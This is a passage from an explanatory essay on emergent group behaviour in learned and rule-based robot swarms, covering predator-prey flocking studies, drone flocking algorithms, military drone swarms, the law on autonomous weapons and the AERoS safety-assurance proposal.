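Prey that all run from the same predator would point the same way even if they hadn't learned to flock. To test for this, Li, Li and Zhao removed the predators after training, and the prey still lined up. When they trained the prey without predators, no flocking developed. With one predator instead of three, flocking developed slightly more slowly.

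The predators' behaviour changed too. Some scattered a flock by driving into its middle, then chased isolated prey. Predators often caught prey at a flock's edge. They sometimes slowed down and gave up when their target joined a flock, which Li, Li and Zhao compare to the confusion that animal groups cause in real predators. The researchers illustrate these tactics with snapshots instead of counts, so it is unclear how common the tactics were.

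### How much the arena decides

Prey trained without predators did not flock, so survival pressure was clearly necessary. It is more doubtful that survival pressure was "sufficient", the word used in the paper's title, because the designers also chose the arena, the senses and the bodies, and these choices affected the result.

Walls made the most visible difference. To speed up training in the walled arena, Li, Li and Zhao replaced the learning predators with ones programmed to turn towards the nearest prey and drive at it at full speed. When prey received no penalty for touching a wall, they flocked much as before but collected along the walls. With a penalty of 0.1, they swirled round the arena instead.

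Li, Li and Zhao call the swirling "enigmatic", but limits on turning may explain part of it. An agent can turn at most 0.5 radians a second. At 0.5 metres a second, the higher of the two speed limits they used, its tightest circle has a radius of about 1 metre, which is also the largest circle that fits inside a square with 2-metre sides. A prey that keeps moving at that speed and avoids the walls has almost no other path. At the lower limit of 0.3 metres a second, the tightest circle has a radius of 0.6 metres, which leaves more room for other paths.

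The same limit may contribute to alignment in the open arena, because no agent can complete a full turn within a ten-second episode. Movement penalties also favour alignment. The penalty for turning as fast as possible is 0.05 a step, five times the penalty for pushing forward as hard as possible, so a prey with no predator nearby does best to hold its heading. Training without these penalties and limits would show how much they matter.

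When Li, Li and Zhao cut the sensing range to a third of the greatest possible distance, alignment fell from 0.82 to 0.75 and spacing rose from 19% to about 20.5%. Relative speed mattered less. Alignment rose to about 0.85 when predators were faster than prey by five to three, and spacing fell to about 17% when prey were faster by the same ratio.

Crowding can also prevent agents from learning to coordinate. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a single goal in square grids 8 to 32 cells wide, with up to half the cells occupied. Agents succeeded reliably only in small, sparse grids. In large or crowded grids, they jammed or moved without order. Under intermediate conditions, coordination repeatedly formed and collapsed.

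Part of that drop comes from the measure, which counts a trial as a success only if every agent arrives. If each agent arrives 99% of the time, two agents both arrive in 98% of trials, but 144 agents all arrive in only 24%. Even so, the unstable middle zone is a reason to be cautious about using a learned rule at densities outside its training. It worked for Li, Li and Zhao, who put 50 prey, five times the training number, in the same arena and saw clear flocks.

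### An invisible prey at every point

In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what such prey had learned. The team included all three researchers from the 2023 study and used the same rewards.

They first used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a network's output among its inputs. The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how a prey turned, but no input had much influence on how hard the prey pushed forward.

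Mi and colleagues then retrained the prey with some inputs hidden. Prey that could not sense their neighbours' headings still lined up, so they must align differently from Reynolds' boids, which match their neighbours' velocities. Without relative positions, the group behaviour disappeared. The paper does not specify whether the hidden positions were those of predators, other prey or both. If predators were hidden, the prey could no longer tell which way to flee, and the result would be weak evidence of how prey respond to one another. In a further test, prey that always pushed forward at full strength still formed compact groups, so steering alone is enough to produce them.

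To see how steering produces a group, Mi and colleagues built what they call an Agent Response Map:

1. Take the positions of all the predators and prey at one moment.
2. Place a virtual prey at a point in the arena. No other agent can sense it, so it changes nothing.
3. Work out what a prey would sense at that point, and feed this into the trained network.
4. Colour the point according to the turning rate that the network chooses.
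5. Repeat for every other point.

The colour on the maps changes abruptly along certain lines, and the real prey gathered along them. These lines match the boundaries of the predators' Voronoi diagram, which assigns each point of the arena to the nearest predator, much as the method of Wang and colleagues assigned points to pursuers. A prey on a boundary is equally far from its two nearest predators.

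### Two predators and the line between them

Suppose two predators stand still at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), with distances in metres. The points equally far from both form the vertical line *x* = 0. Suppose also that each prey runs directly away from the nearest predator. This is much simpler than the learned rule, but it produces the same line. (The example ignores the arena's joined edges, which add a second line.)

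| Prey's position | Nearest predator | Distance to it | Direction of flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.5) | Right | 0.52 m | Up, 17 degrees to the left |
| (0.25, 0.5) | Right | 0.56 m | Up, 27 degrees to the left |
| (0.05, 0.5) | Right | 0.67 m | Up, 42 degrees to the left |
| (−0.05, 0.5) | Left | 0.67 m | Up, 42 degrees to the right |

The first two positions are 10 centimetres apart, and the direction of flight differs by 10 degrees. The last two are also 10 centimetres apart but lie on opposite sides of the line, and the direction differs by 84 degrees. A response map of this rule would therefore have a sharp edge at *x* = 0.

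A prey to the right of the line runs up and to the left until it crosses. The left predator is then nearer, so the prey turns up and to the right and crosses back. The sideways movements cancel and the upward ones add up, so the prey weaves along the line, away from both predators. Another prey that starts on the left ends up moving up the same line, so the two are close together with similar headings, although neither has responded to the other. Prey that start below the predators run down the line instead.

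In *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025), two four-legged robots learn to herd a physical wheeled robot, the "sheep", which follows nearly the same rule. It moves away from the nearest herder, and goes faster the closer that herder is. By the same geometry, two herders behind the sheep, one on either side, should drive it along the line midway between them.

### Tests of the map

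Mi and colleagues measured how steeply the response changed from point to point. The steepness peaked at about 40 near the boundaries and stayed below 5 elsewhere. They then kept the predators still, let them move for a while and stopped them again. The prey settled about 0.05 simulation units from the nearest boundary, strayed while the predators moved, and returned within 30 seconds after the predators stopped. When the predators were twice as fast as the prey, the prey strayed farther and took longer to return.

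Prey that followed three hand-written flocking models settled about 0.10 from the boundary, twice as far as the prey that learned their behaviour. The models were Reynolds' boids; the Vicsek model, in which each agent takes on the average heading of its neighbours; and a model by Couzin and others that combines attraction, repulsion and alignment. When the team gave the prey a sudden push, those that had learned stayed within 0.15 of the boundary and soon returned, while those following any of the three models strayed farther.

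This comparison favours the learned prey. The written models describe how flock members respond to one another, not how they escape, and Mi and colleagues do not explain how they made prey that followed these models react to predators. A written rule for fleeing the nearest predator would be a harder test for the learned prey, because the two-predator example suggests that it would also bring prey to the boundary.

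Mi and colleagues also applied the method to robots trained to fill a given shape, such as a star or the letter B. Here the map showed the critic's estimates of future reward. The highest estimates were in the empty middle at first, then moved towards the edge as robots filled the middle. The designers had specified the shape in this case, so the map explains how the robots formed it.

### What the map leaves unexplained

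Mi and colleagues conclude that the prey implicitly learn the geometry of their surroundings and use it as a target. The maps show only that the prey end up on the boundary. In the two-predator example, they get there just by running away, and nothing in that rule represents a boundary. The learned network may contain such a representation, but a map of its responses cannot show whether it does.

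The boundary also can't explain why prey line up when there are no predators, because there is then no Voronoi diagram. That alignment was Li, Li and Zhao's main evidence that the prey do more than flee. But each prey senses its own position and heading, and all the prey run copies of one network, so they could line up by turning towards the same compass direction without responding to one another.

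There is some evidence that the prey learned a shared preferred direction. Mi and colleagues found that the horizontal and vertical positions of the nearest predator affected turning differently, although the arena has no preferred direction, and they suggest that training introduced a directional bias. But Li, Li and Zhao saw several flocks with different headings at once, which a single shared direction would not produce. Hiding each prey's own heading during training would help settle the question.

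Mi and colleagues describe swirling as a way to avoid walls, but their evidence has a different weakness. To separate the effect of walls from that of predators, they changed the prey's inputs so that the nearest predator always seemed to be at the prey's own position. The prey swirled without hitting the walls, and the critic's estimates were lower near the walls. But the input they used, (0, 0), also fills the slot when no predator is in range, so the network may have responded as if the arena held no predators. The test still shows that prey can swirl without information about where a predator is, but not necessarily what they do when one is close.

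Each map covers a single moment, and its colours depend on the heading assigned to the virtual prey. Inspecting a robot swarm this way would take many maps, and could still miss an arrangement of robots that nobody had thought to try.

### Learned teams on real robots

Mi and colleagues report no physical trials of the predators and prey, but other researchers have moved learned contests onto real robots. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues trained two teams of robot cars to build a two-floor structure from blocks and ramps. There was one block too few for both teams to finish, so only one could win. The researchers trained the teams in turns. When one team was winning often enough, they froze its rule and trained the other until it found a counter-strategy.

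A car from one team learned to drive into the other team's area and raise a block, which stopped its opponents from finishing. This blocking appeared in the fast training simulator, in a slower and more realistic one, and on the real cars. Another car took a block from the opponents' structure and used it to complete its own team's. Zhao and colleagues show this "stealing" in a picture but do not say whether it happened on the real cars.

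Zhao and colleagues measured the reality gap only between the two simulators. All the cars act at the same instant in the fast simulator, but in the realistic one, as on real cars, some actions take longer than others, so team-mates drift out of step. The share of contests that either team won fell from 73% in the fast simulator to 43% in the realistic one. They then made the cars randomly skip actions during training and started some training runs from situations collected in the realistic simulator. With both changes, the realistic-simulator figure rose to 67%. Each realistic-simulator figure comes from only 30 contests, so 43% and 67% are 13 and 20 wins.

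*Policy Gradient with Self-Attention for Model-Free Distributed Nonlinear Multi-Agent Games* (2025) reports another chase that transferred from simulation to real robots. The researchers trained three pursuers and three evaders in simulation, then ran them without further training on small wheeled robots at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where complex chases also appeared. The robots had safety filters, which override a command that would cause a collision. In one game the filters stopped every robot because none could get past the others in a tight space. As with the cleaning robots that waited for each other, a precaution that is sensible for each robot separately caused the standstill.

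Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, trained pursuers to work with unfamiliar team-mates, then ran the learned rules on small drones and four-legged robots without retraining. Three pursuers chased two targets that were twice as fast. In the open, it would take six pursuers to close every exit around such a target, but here walls and obstacles helped to corner it. The targets followed a programmed escape rule, so they could not learn to counter the pursuers. Cameras around the room located every robot, and one central planner ran the learned rules for the team, so these were not robot swarms in the strict sense.

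With unfamiliar partners in the arena layout used for training, the pursuers succeeded in 82% of chases. In randomly generated layouts they succeeded in 44%, and 55% of the chases involved a collision. When the membership of four-legged robot teams changed during the chase, capture rates were 57% to 63% and collision rates were 33% to 40%. Li, Xue and colleagues also ran the learned rules on physical robots, but they do not identify any of these figures as results from those robots, so it is unclear how reliably the rules worked on them.

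Rules written by people sometimes outperformed learning. One of the unfamiliar partners followed a rule based on the group chase of Janosov and colleagues. In tests with a single target, a team using this rule succeeded 98% of the time, compared with about 80% for teams that combined learning with a simple chase.

Some learned tactics have appeared only in simulation. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pursuing drones trained against a target that was also learning. They learned to coordinate their attempts to intercept it, and adapted when an attempt failed. The researchers plan to move these tactics to real drones, but say that sensor noise and physics missing from the simulation may change them.

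### Wanted catches, unplanned tactics

The robots learned or evolved their rules, but people wrote the movement limits, often the opponents' behaviour, and the rewards that defined success. Blocking, stealing, flocking and swirling all scored well, although the rewards did not specify them.

Li, Li and Zhao hoped to see flocking without specifying it, and were surprised by how many other behaviours emerged with it. Zhao and colleagues wanted their teams to win, and blocking helped them do so. A designer who wanted both structures built would have considered blocking a failure, and nobody wanted the standstill.

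The researchers could explain some of these behaviours only after training. Mi and colleagues needed a trained network before they could draw a map, and the boundary they found surprised them. As the two-predator example shows, a rule of fleeing the nearest predator would have suggested the boundary, but they would first have had to guess that the prey would learn that rule.

Blocking and three-against-three chases have appeared on physical robots, but the flocks, the swirling and the net-carrying drones' tactics have so far appeared only in simulation. None of the researchers reports serious harm, although a pursuer that collides in a third of its chases would be unsafe near people.

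## Drones that fly by flocking rules, in the laboratory and in war

A drone that collides with its neighbour may crash, whereas a wheeled robot can usually carry on. Under rules like Reynolds', each member of a flock keeps correcting its position and velocity in response to its neighbours. In a simulation, these corrections take effect at once and the flock settles. A real drone has to receive a neighbour's position by radio, process it and change speed, and by then the neighbour has moved.

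### Correcting a gap with old information

Suppose two drones hover 8 metres apart when the rule calls for 10. Once a second, each corrects a fixed share of the error, moving away from the other if they are too close and towards it if they are too far apart.

| Age of the drones' information | Share of the error each corrects | Gap in metres, second by second |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Half | 8, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 |
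| One second old | Half | 8, 10, 12, 12, 10, 8, 8 |
| One second old | All | 8, 12, 16, 12, 0 |
| One second old | A quarter | 8, 9, 10, 10.5, 10.5, 10.25, 10 |

In the second row, the gap is correct after one second, but both drones are still reacting to the old reading of 8 metres, so they move apart again. They later overshoot in the other direction, and the swings never stop. If each drone corrects the whole error, the swings grow and the drones collide after four seconds. With gentle corrections, the drones overshoot slightly and then settle.

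The same delay also requires more space between drones at higher speeds. At 8 metres a second, a drone flies 8 metres during a one-second delay. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 5.3 metres to stop, for a total of 13.3 metres. Two such drones flying at each other need nearly 27 metres. At 32 metres a second, they would need about 235 metres, because the distance flown during the delay grows in proportion to speed and the braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

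Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013), in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, built a simulator that includes the imperfections of real drones. Its drones accelerate at no more than 6 metres per second squared and take about a second to make most of a change in velocity. Their sensors update five times a second, and their satellite positioning is off by more than 2.5 metres half the time. Radio range is limited, messages arrive up to two seconds late, and random gusts disturb every movement.

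In the simulations, delay made flocks oscillate in flight and when hovering around a target. Random noise sometimes reduced the oscillation of hovering drones by keeping them from swinging in step. Weaker repulsion also reduced oscillation, as expected from the table.

The main remedy was an alignment rule that works like friction. Each drone shifts its velocity towards a neighbour's by *C* times the difference between the two velocities, divided by the square of the distance between the drones. If *C* is 20 square metres and a neighbour 10 metres away flies 2 metres a second faster, the shift is 0.4 metres a second. At 5 metres it is 1.6. Two drones that swing apart or together have different velocities, so the rule slows the swing. But very strong friction can keep a flock that starts from rest from moving, because each drone matches its stationary neighbours.

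Virágh and colleagues flew nine quadcopters by flocking rules near Budapest for 20 minutes, at 3.5 metres a second, inside a virtual square with 120-metre sides. Small oscillations appeared near the walls and soon died out.

### A rule based on braking distance

The friction rule weakens with distance in the same way at every speed, so fast drones start matching velocities too late. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) report in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* that their earlier system could not fly faster than 4 metres a second. They replaced its alignment term with one based on a braking curve.

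The curve gives the largest velocity difference allowed between two drones at each distance. If *r* is the distance left to a chosen stopping point short of the neighbour and *a* is the preferred braking rate, the limit is roughly √(2*ar*). Very close to the stopping point, a straight line replaces the square root. With *a* at 2 metres per second squared, two drones may differ by 6 metres per second when *r* is 9 metres, by 4 when it is 4 metres and by 2 when it is 1 metre. A drone corrects a fixed share of any excess over the limit and does not respond to smaller differences. Faster drones therefore start adjusting when they are farther apart, as faster drivers leave a longer gap on a motorway.

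The complete rule runs on each drone's own computer and adds up these velocities:

1. a constant flocking speed in the drone's present direction;
2. repulsion from any drone within a set distance, stronger the closer it is;
3. the braking-curve alignment with each neighbour;
4. a similar alignment with imaginary drones at the walls, which fly inwards, and at obstacles, which fly outwards.

The drone then caps the total at a maximum speed. Unlike Reynolds' rules, these include no attraction, so the walls keep the flock from drifting apart.

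### Tuning eleven numbers

The rule has eleven adjustable numbers, and changing one alters the best values of others. Vásárhelyi and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good values, testing 100 sets in each of 150 generations. Each test was a ten-minute simulation of 100 drones with noise and a one-second delay. One search took two to six days on a supercomputer.

The fitness function multiplied six scores between 0 and 1, for avoiding collisions, staying inside the walls, flying in the same direction, keeping up speed, forming large clusters and leaving no drone isolated. Because the scores were multiplied, high scores on some couldn't make up for a very low score on another. The best rules scored 0.92 at 4 metres a second, 0.87 at 6 and 0.80 at 8. When the team ran each of them 100 more times, the averages fell to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, with occasional collisions.

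Those collisions come partly from the scoring. The algorithm improves a rule by small steps, so the collision score has to fall gradually as collisions increase, so that a poor rule scores better if it causes slightly fewer of them. A tighter flock can then score higher overall despite a few collisions, because it does better on direction and connection. The designers would never accept that with real drones, so before flying they strengthened the repulsion and the alignment by hand and made the walls act from farther away but less strongly. This made the flock sparser and more sluggish than the evolved one.

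The researchers had expected a strong repulsion at close range to work best, but the search algorithm found that a gentle repulsion starting farther out worked better.

Drones flying faster needed better radio. At 32 metres a second, with a range of 320 metres, the simulated flock of 100 averaged between three and four collisions per run. The collisions disappeared when the delay was below one second and the range above about 240 metres. This range is close to the 235 metres in the head-on example, although that example leaves out almost everything else in the model.

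### Thirty drones in a square

Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew 30 quadcopters at the same altitude in a virtual arena 200 to 260 metres wide, at 4, 6 and 8 metres a second. No central computer steered them. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity, and nearby drones typically received 40 to 80% of the messages. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 metres, but long outages began beyond 50 metres. When a drone stopped hearing from a neighbour, it assumed the neighbour was still flying the same way.

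The drones did not collide with one another, the walls or the virtual obstacles. The average distance to the nearest neighbour was 12 to 30 metres, and the smallest gap stayed between about 5 and 15 metres, with positioning errors of 2 to 3 metres. These figures come from flights selected as stable and typical, so they are weak evidence of how often flights went less well.

In the empty square, the flock settled into one of two patterns. At 4 metres a second it shuttled along the diagonals, bunching and spreading as it bounced out of the corners, and at 8 it flew in a near-circle. The drones' rules did not specify either pattern, and the fitness function did not reward them. When there were obstacles, the flock moved in a livelier and less repetitive way, splitting and turning around them.

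The walls help produce these patterns, but they could also endanger a larger flock. Drones at the front slow down for a wall while those behind push forward, as people do in a crowd, and Vásárhelyi and colleagues warn that the gaps at the front may become dangerously small.

### One number that changes the pattern

A more recent project set out to control which pattern appears. *The Rise of Intelligent Drone Swarms* (Theraulaz and Hattenberger, 2026), a review in *Europhysics News*, describes drones that follow two rules taken from schooling fish, alignment and attraction. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) gives the details. Each drone responds to the two neighbours that influence it most. One number, called a gain, sets how strongly it turns to match their headings, and a second gain sets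 how strongly it turns towards them.

Polarisation measures how closely the drones' headings agree. It is 1 if they all fly the same way and close to 0 if their headings are scattered. If attraction is held constant, the drones "swarm" when alignment is weak, staying together while flying in different directions, and "school" when it is strong, flying together in the same direction. Polarisation fluctuates most in a critical region between the two, where small disturbances have large effects, much as in other phase transitions.

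In April 2025, Verdoucq and colleagues flew ten drones outdoors near Bordeaux in winds of about 20 kilometres an hour. When they abruptly raised the alignment gain from 0.075 to 0.4, the drones went from swarming to schooling in about 5 seconds, but the return to swarming took about 15. They suggest that strong alignment forces the drones into line, whereas weak alignment only allows small disturbances to pull them out of it. An operator would therefore need to allow more time for a flock to loosen than to align.

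The pattern also depends on the number of drones. In simulation, doubling the flock to 20 drones doubled the alignment gain needed. A gain of 0.1 fully aligned ten drones, but by that scaling it would leave 20 in the critical region. A flock could therefore change its pattern when drones join or are lost, even if each drone's rule stays the same.

The change also came at lower gains in simulation than in real flight. The critical region ran from 0.05 to 0.075 for simulated drones and from about 0.1 to 0.2 for real ones. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to their simplified model of how a drone responds to a command. Someone who used the simulation to choose a gain of 0.1 for a steady school would have put the real flock at the edge of its least steady region.

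Theraulaz and Hattenberger present the critical region as an opportunity, since a flock there can be both stable and quick to react. When an extra drone flew at the real flock as an intruder, the flock turned or split and usually regained order within about 6 seconds. Simulated flocks recovered faster in the critical region than when schooling. Verdoucq and colleagues caution that the same sensitivity makes a flock more vulnerable to measurement errors and gusts, a point the review leaves out.

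These drones were also less independent than those of Vásárhelyi and colleagues. Each had its own control program and followed a local rule, but all the commands went through a ground station, which reported positions once a second.

### What armed forces call a swarm

Flocking rules tell drones how to fly together, but armed forces mostly want drones that divide targets among themselves, which they also call swarms. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, writes that swarm drones rely on AI to communicate with one another, find targets and divide up tasks. Large numbers alone do not make a swarm, and Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* contrasts recent massed attacks with research programmes that aim to build groups able to adapt. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence institute RUSI, complains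 that people often refer to swarming "with little understanding of what is possible today".

The most detailed overview is *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article that The Straits Times republished in March 2026. The simplest systems it describes only "deconflict", which means they keep weapons from all choosing the same target. Britain's Brimstone missile has done this for more than 20 years. When several fly together, the first attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on.

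Several newer systems leave the choice of target to a person:

- Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, lets drones find their way to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them to strike targets that the operator has identified.
- Swarmer, another Ukrainian firm, links one scout and two bombers under one operator, who finds a target with the scout. The bombers then engage it automatically. Reports of a first success date from September 2025, and the company says it has tested groups of up to 25.
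- Nemyx, from the American company Auterion, lets drones attack targets in order of priority after an operator has selected them. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The US Department of War released a video of a test in January 2026.

Most of these descriptions come from the makers. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks that link them are hard to expand.

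Chinese work relies more on animal models. In January 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* reported on a simulation at Beihang University, which has close links to the Chinese military. Defending drones learned to single out the most vulnerable opponents, as hawks do, and attacking drones learned to dodge, as doves do. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the research in April 2024.

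Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University, told the newspaper that the simulation modelled flight more realistically than other animal-inspired work but was a relatively minor advance. He doubts that such rules are ready for battle, because drones can't yet perceive one another well enough. They depend on radio, which an enemy can jam. A single five-against-five result is also weak evidence of how larger groups would perform.

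| System | What people decide | What the drones work out | Does it depend on unspecified group behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika | Area, targets, moment of attack | Routes and circling | No |
| Swarmer | Target | How to engage it | No |
| Nemyx | Targets | Who attacks, and replacements | No |
| Hawks and doves | Each side's aims | Pursuit and escape | Possibly, but the result doesn't show it |

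In the first three examples, the designers specified how the drones share the work. An operator may not know which drone will hit a given target, but the makers describe only outcomes that they wrote into the software. The hawks and doves are closer to the learned chases of the previous section, in which tactics appeared that nobody had written into the rewards. A win in 5.3 seconds doesn't show whether such tactics appeared here too.

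### The drone that jumps the queue

According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U attack drone can search for and select targets itself. The Straits Times describes a simple form of cooperation in which the colour of each V2U's wings sets its place in the order of attack. The second drone watches the first and takes over its target if it misses. If a drone loses sight of the one ahead, it may attack out of turn and draw its followers along with it.

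The article does not explain the mechanism further, but a simple version of the rule shows how the mistake could spread. Suppose five drones each attack the target one place below their predecessor's, and smoke hides the first drone from the second. The second drone concludes that the first is gone and switches to the first target. The third drone then moves up to the second target, and the fourth and fifth each move up one place as well. Two drones are now attacking the first target and none is attacking the fifth, although every drone followed its rule and only one had a blocked view. As with the broken robots that anchor a swarm, the damage spreads because healthy members rely on a neighbour whose information is wrong.

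This shift would be an unwanted group behaviour that nobody had written into the rule. But an engineer could predict it on paper, and we would learn nothing about flocking from it.

The weakness is poorly documented. The article names no source for it, and Long War Journal's longer account of the drone, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), doesn't mention it. The evidence that V2Us cooperate at all is also thin. It rests largely on Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us. He reported that seven of them formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 before diving at vehicles and people near a market, and that they used their wing colours to recognise one another and stay in formation. Calibre Defence repeats his account without independent confirmation. Recognising neighbours by colour would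 not show that the drones follow a fixed order of attack. Ukraine's military intelligence, which published the drone's components, did not say whether it can swarm.

Sources disagree about whether the V2U drone is fully autonomous. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, calls it "likely" fully autonomous because Ukrainian analysts found no communication parts for operator control. Long War Journal reports that the drone carries a router and a SIM card, and that an operator can fly it manually over a mobile-phone network. The sources may be describing different versions of the drone.

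The circle over the village may have been milling that nobody specified, or it may equally have been a programmed holding pattern. Observers on the ground cannot tell which, as with the four identical circles of Vega and Nowzari, and the people who could read the code are in Russia.

### Is an unpredictable weapon unlawful?

The legal debate is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, argues that this law is difficult to obey with weapons whose effects are hard to predict and limit. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. That is hard for a commander who doesn't know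 what a weapon will hit, or when and where. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest.

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, so a commander who releases one without being able to limit its effects may break the law even without a new treaty. One could also argue that the law is concerned with a weapon's effects rather than with each movement. The path of each buzzing BOBbot, for example, is unpredictable, but the group's overall behaviour is predictable. On this view, a swarm confined to a small area with no civilians could be lawful even if nobody could predict where each drone would go.

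That reply has merit, but it depends on predicting the group's behaviour reliably. In simulations by Verdoucq and colleagues, the drones needed a different alignment gain when their number doubled, and a swarm in battle would constantly lose members. A geofence in the software would help only while the drones could determine their position, which is the first thing jamming would threaten.

Group behaviour is also a small part of the legal problem. If Beskrestnov's account is right and the people at Velykyi Burluk were civilians, the failure would have been the drones' choice of target, and a single V2U could have made the same choice. A group that attacks targets picked by an operator raises fewer legal difficulties, even if the drones decide among themselves which drone attacks which target.

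Unpredictability could make a weapon useless to its owner without making it unlawful, since a commander has little reason to want drones that abandon a target by mistake. Yet jamming in Ukraine has made remote control harder, and military analysts told The Wall Street Journal that this has strengthened Chinese interest in drones that act on their own. CSIS reports that Russia has kept deploying the V2U despite civilian casualties, so Russia evidently still considers the drone usable even though it selects targets unreliably.

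The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts will instead spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

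The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the stronger mandate. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Ukraine, where companies are building several of the systems described above, was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

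### Flocks that nobody steers and targets that somebody picks

People wrote all the flocking rules. For the rule that flew 30 drones, an evolutionary algorithm chose most of the parameter values, and people then changed some of them by hand. The designers wanted flocks that stayed together without colliding, and had not asked for the diagonals or circles that appeared. Verdoucq and colleagues mapped their patterns in simulation first, so they foresaw the change from swarming to schooling, but not where it would happen in the air.

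The flocks worked on real drones and caused no reported harm. Reports link the V2U to civilian casualties but don't establish that any group behaviour that nobody specified contributed to them. The military systems whose workings are public mostly avoid such behaviour because their designers fix in advance how the drones divide the work.

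## A proposal for certifying a swarm: AERoS

Engineers usually show that a machine is safe by writing down what each part must do, testing the parts, and then testing the assembled machine against its specification. This works badly for a robot swarm. The cleaning robots in the sports hall all did what their code required, but most of them still ended up in a clump, a problem that testing any single robot would not have revealed.

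*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), short for Assurance of Emergent Behaviour in Autonomous Robotic Swarms, proposes a way to build a safety argument for a robot swarm. The team, mostly at the University of Bristol, adapted it from AMLAS, which is guidance for machine-learning components. They point out that the international safety standards for industrial and service robots cover individual robots but not behaviour that emerges from the swarm as a whole.

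The example in AERoS is a cloakroom at an event with 50 to 10,000 guests. Robots move among the public as they collect jackets in small boxes, store them and bring them back.

| Stage | What it takes in | What it produces | In the cloakroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Hazards, and descriptions of the surroundings, the robots and the wanted group behaviour | Safety requirements for the whole swarm | Robots must not block critical paths |
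| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements from stage 1 | Measurable limits | Robots stay below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of a guest |
| 3. Data | The limits from stage 2 | What to measure, where to test, and what information each robot may use | A box counts as delivered only when all four feet are in the delivery zone |
| 4. Modelling the behaviour | The limits, the data requirements and the test environment | A rule for the robots that does the job in tests | Designers can cap speed or add a camera to reduce collisions |
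| 5. Verification | The rule, the limits and a set of test scenarios | A log of which limits the rule meets | One scenario has so many boxes that they form an obstacle |
| 6. Deployment | The verified rule and the descriptions from stage 1 | Results from physical robots, and a log of expected differences between tests and reality | A trial takes place in a storage area away from emergency services |

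At each stage the engineers also write a structured argument that links every safety claim to its evidence. Together, the six arguments form the safety case. The stages can repeat, so the designers may go back and change the robots' rule after a failed test.

Under AERoS, the designers specify the range in which measurements of the group must stay, much as Vega and Nowzari define a group behaviour as a region of marker values. Nobody has to program the group behaviour into a robot. The rule each robot follows can be hand-written, copied from nature or evolved.

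### One limit, from hazard to test

One requirement is that the swarm "shall have < 10% of its agents stationary" outside the delivery zone at any moment. A robot counts as stationary if it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. The limit is meant to guard against blocked paths. A specialist in safety-critical systems reviewed the requirements, and the team tried all but one of them in a 3D simulation of its laboratory. For the verification stage, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest modelling the modes that robots switch between and using a monitor that times how long each robot stands still.

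Because the limit is a percentage, the number of robots allowed to stand still depends on the size of the swarm. In a swarm of ten or fewer, one stationary robot breaks the limit. In a swarm of 41, four robots may stand still, and four robots 25 centimetres wide can fill a one-metre doorway, so the fire exit needs its own limit.

The 2023 paper describes the process without working through a complete example. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) later tested two limits in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, with five robots carrying three platforms to a delivery zone in an arena 3.7 metres square. They ran 1,000 simulated trials of 200 seconds and recorded each robot's velocity and whether it was in the delivery zone. Their analysis showed that the swarm could break the limit on stationary robots, and they suggest spreading the robots out better. They did not test this limit on physical robots.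 The cameras tracking the real robots once lost sight of one for 22.8 seconds, so they could not always have shown whether a robot had stood still for ten seconds.

The fire exit rule went through the full set of tests. It says that no robot may enter a red zone 85 centimetres wide and 185 long in front of the exit. In the model built from the simple simulator, a robot was in the zone for 14 of the 200 seconds. A more detailed simulator, which included physics and ran the same code as the real robots, gave an average of 46 seconds over ten trials. In five trials with real robots, the average was 73 seconds. The swarm failed at every level, and the time in the zone rose as the tests became more realistic.

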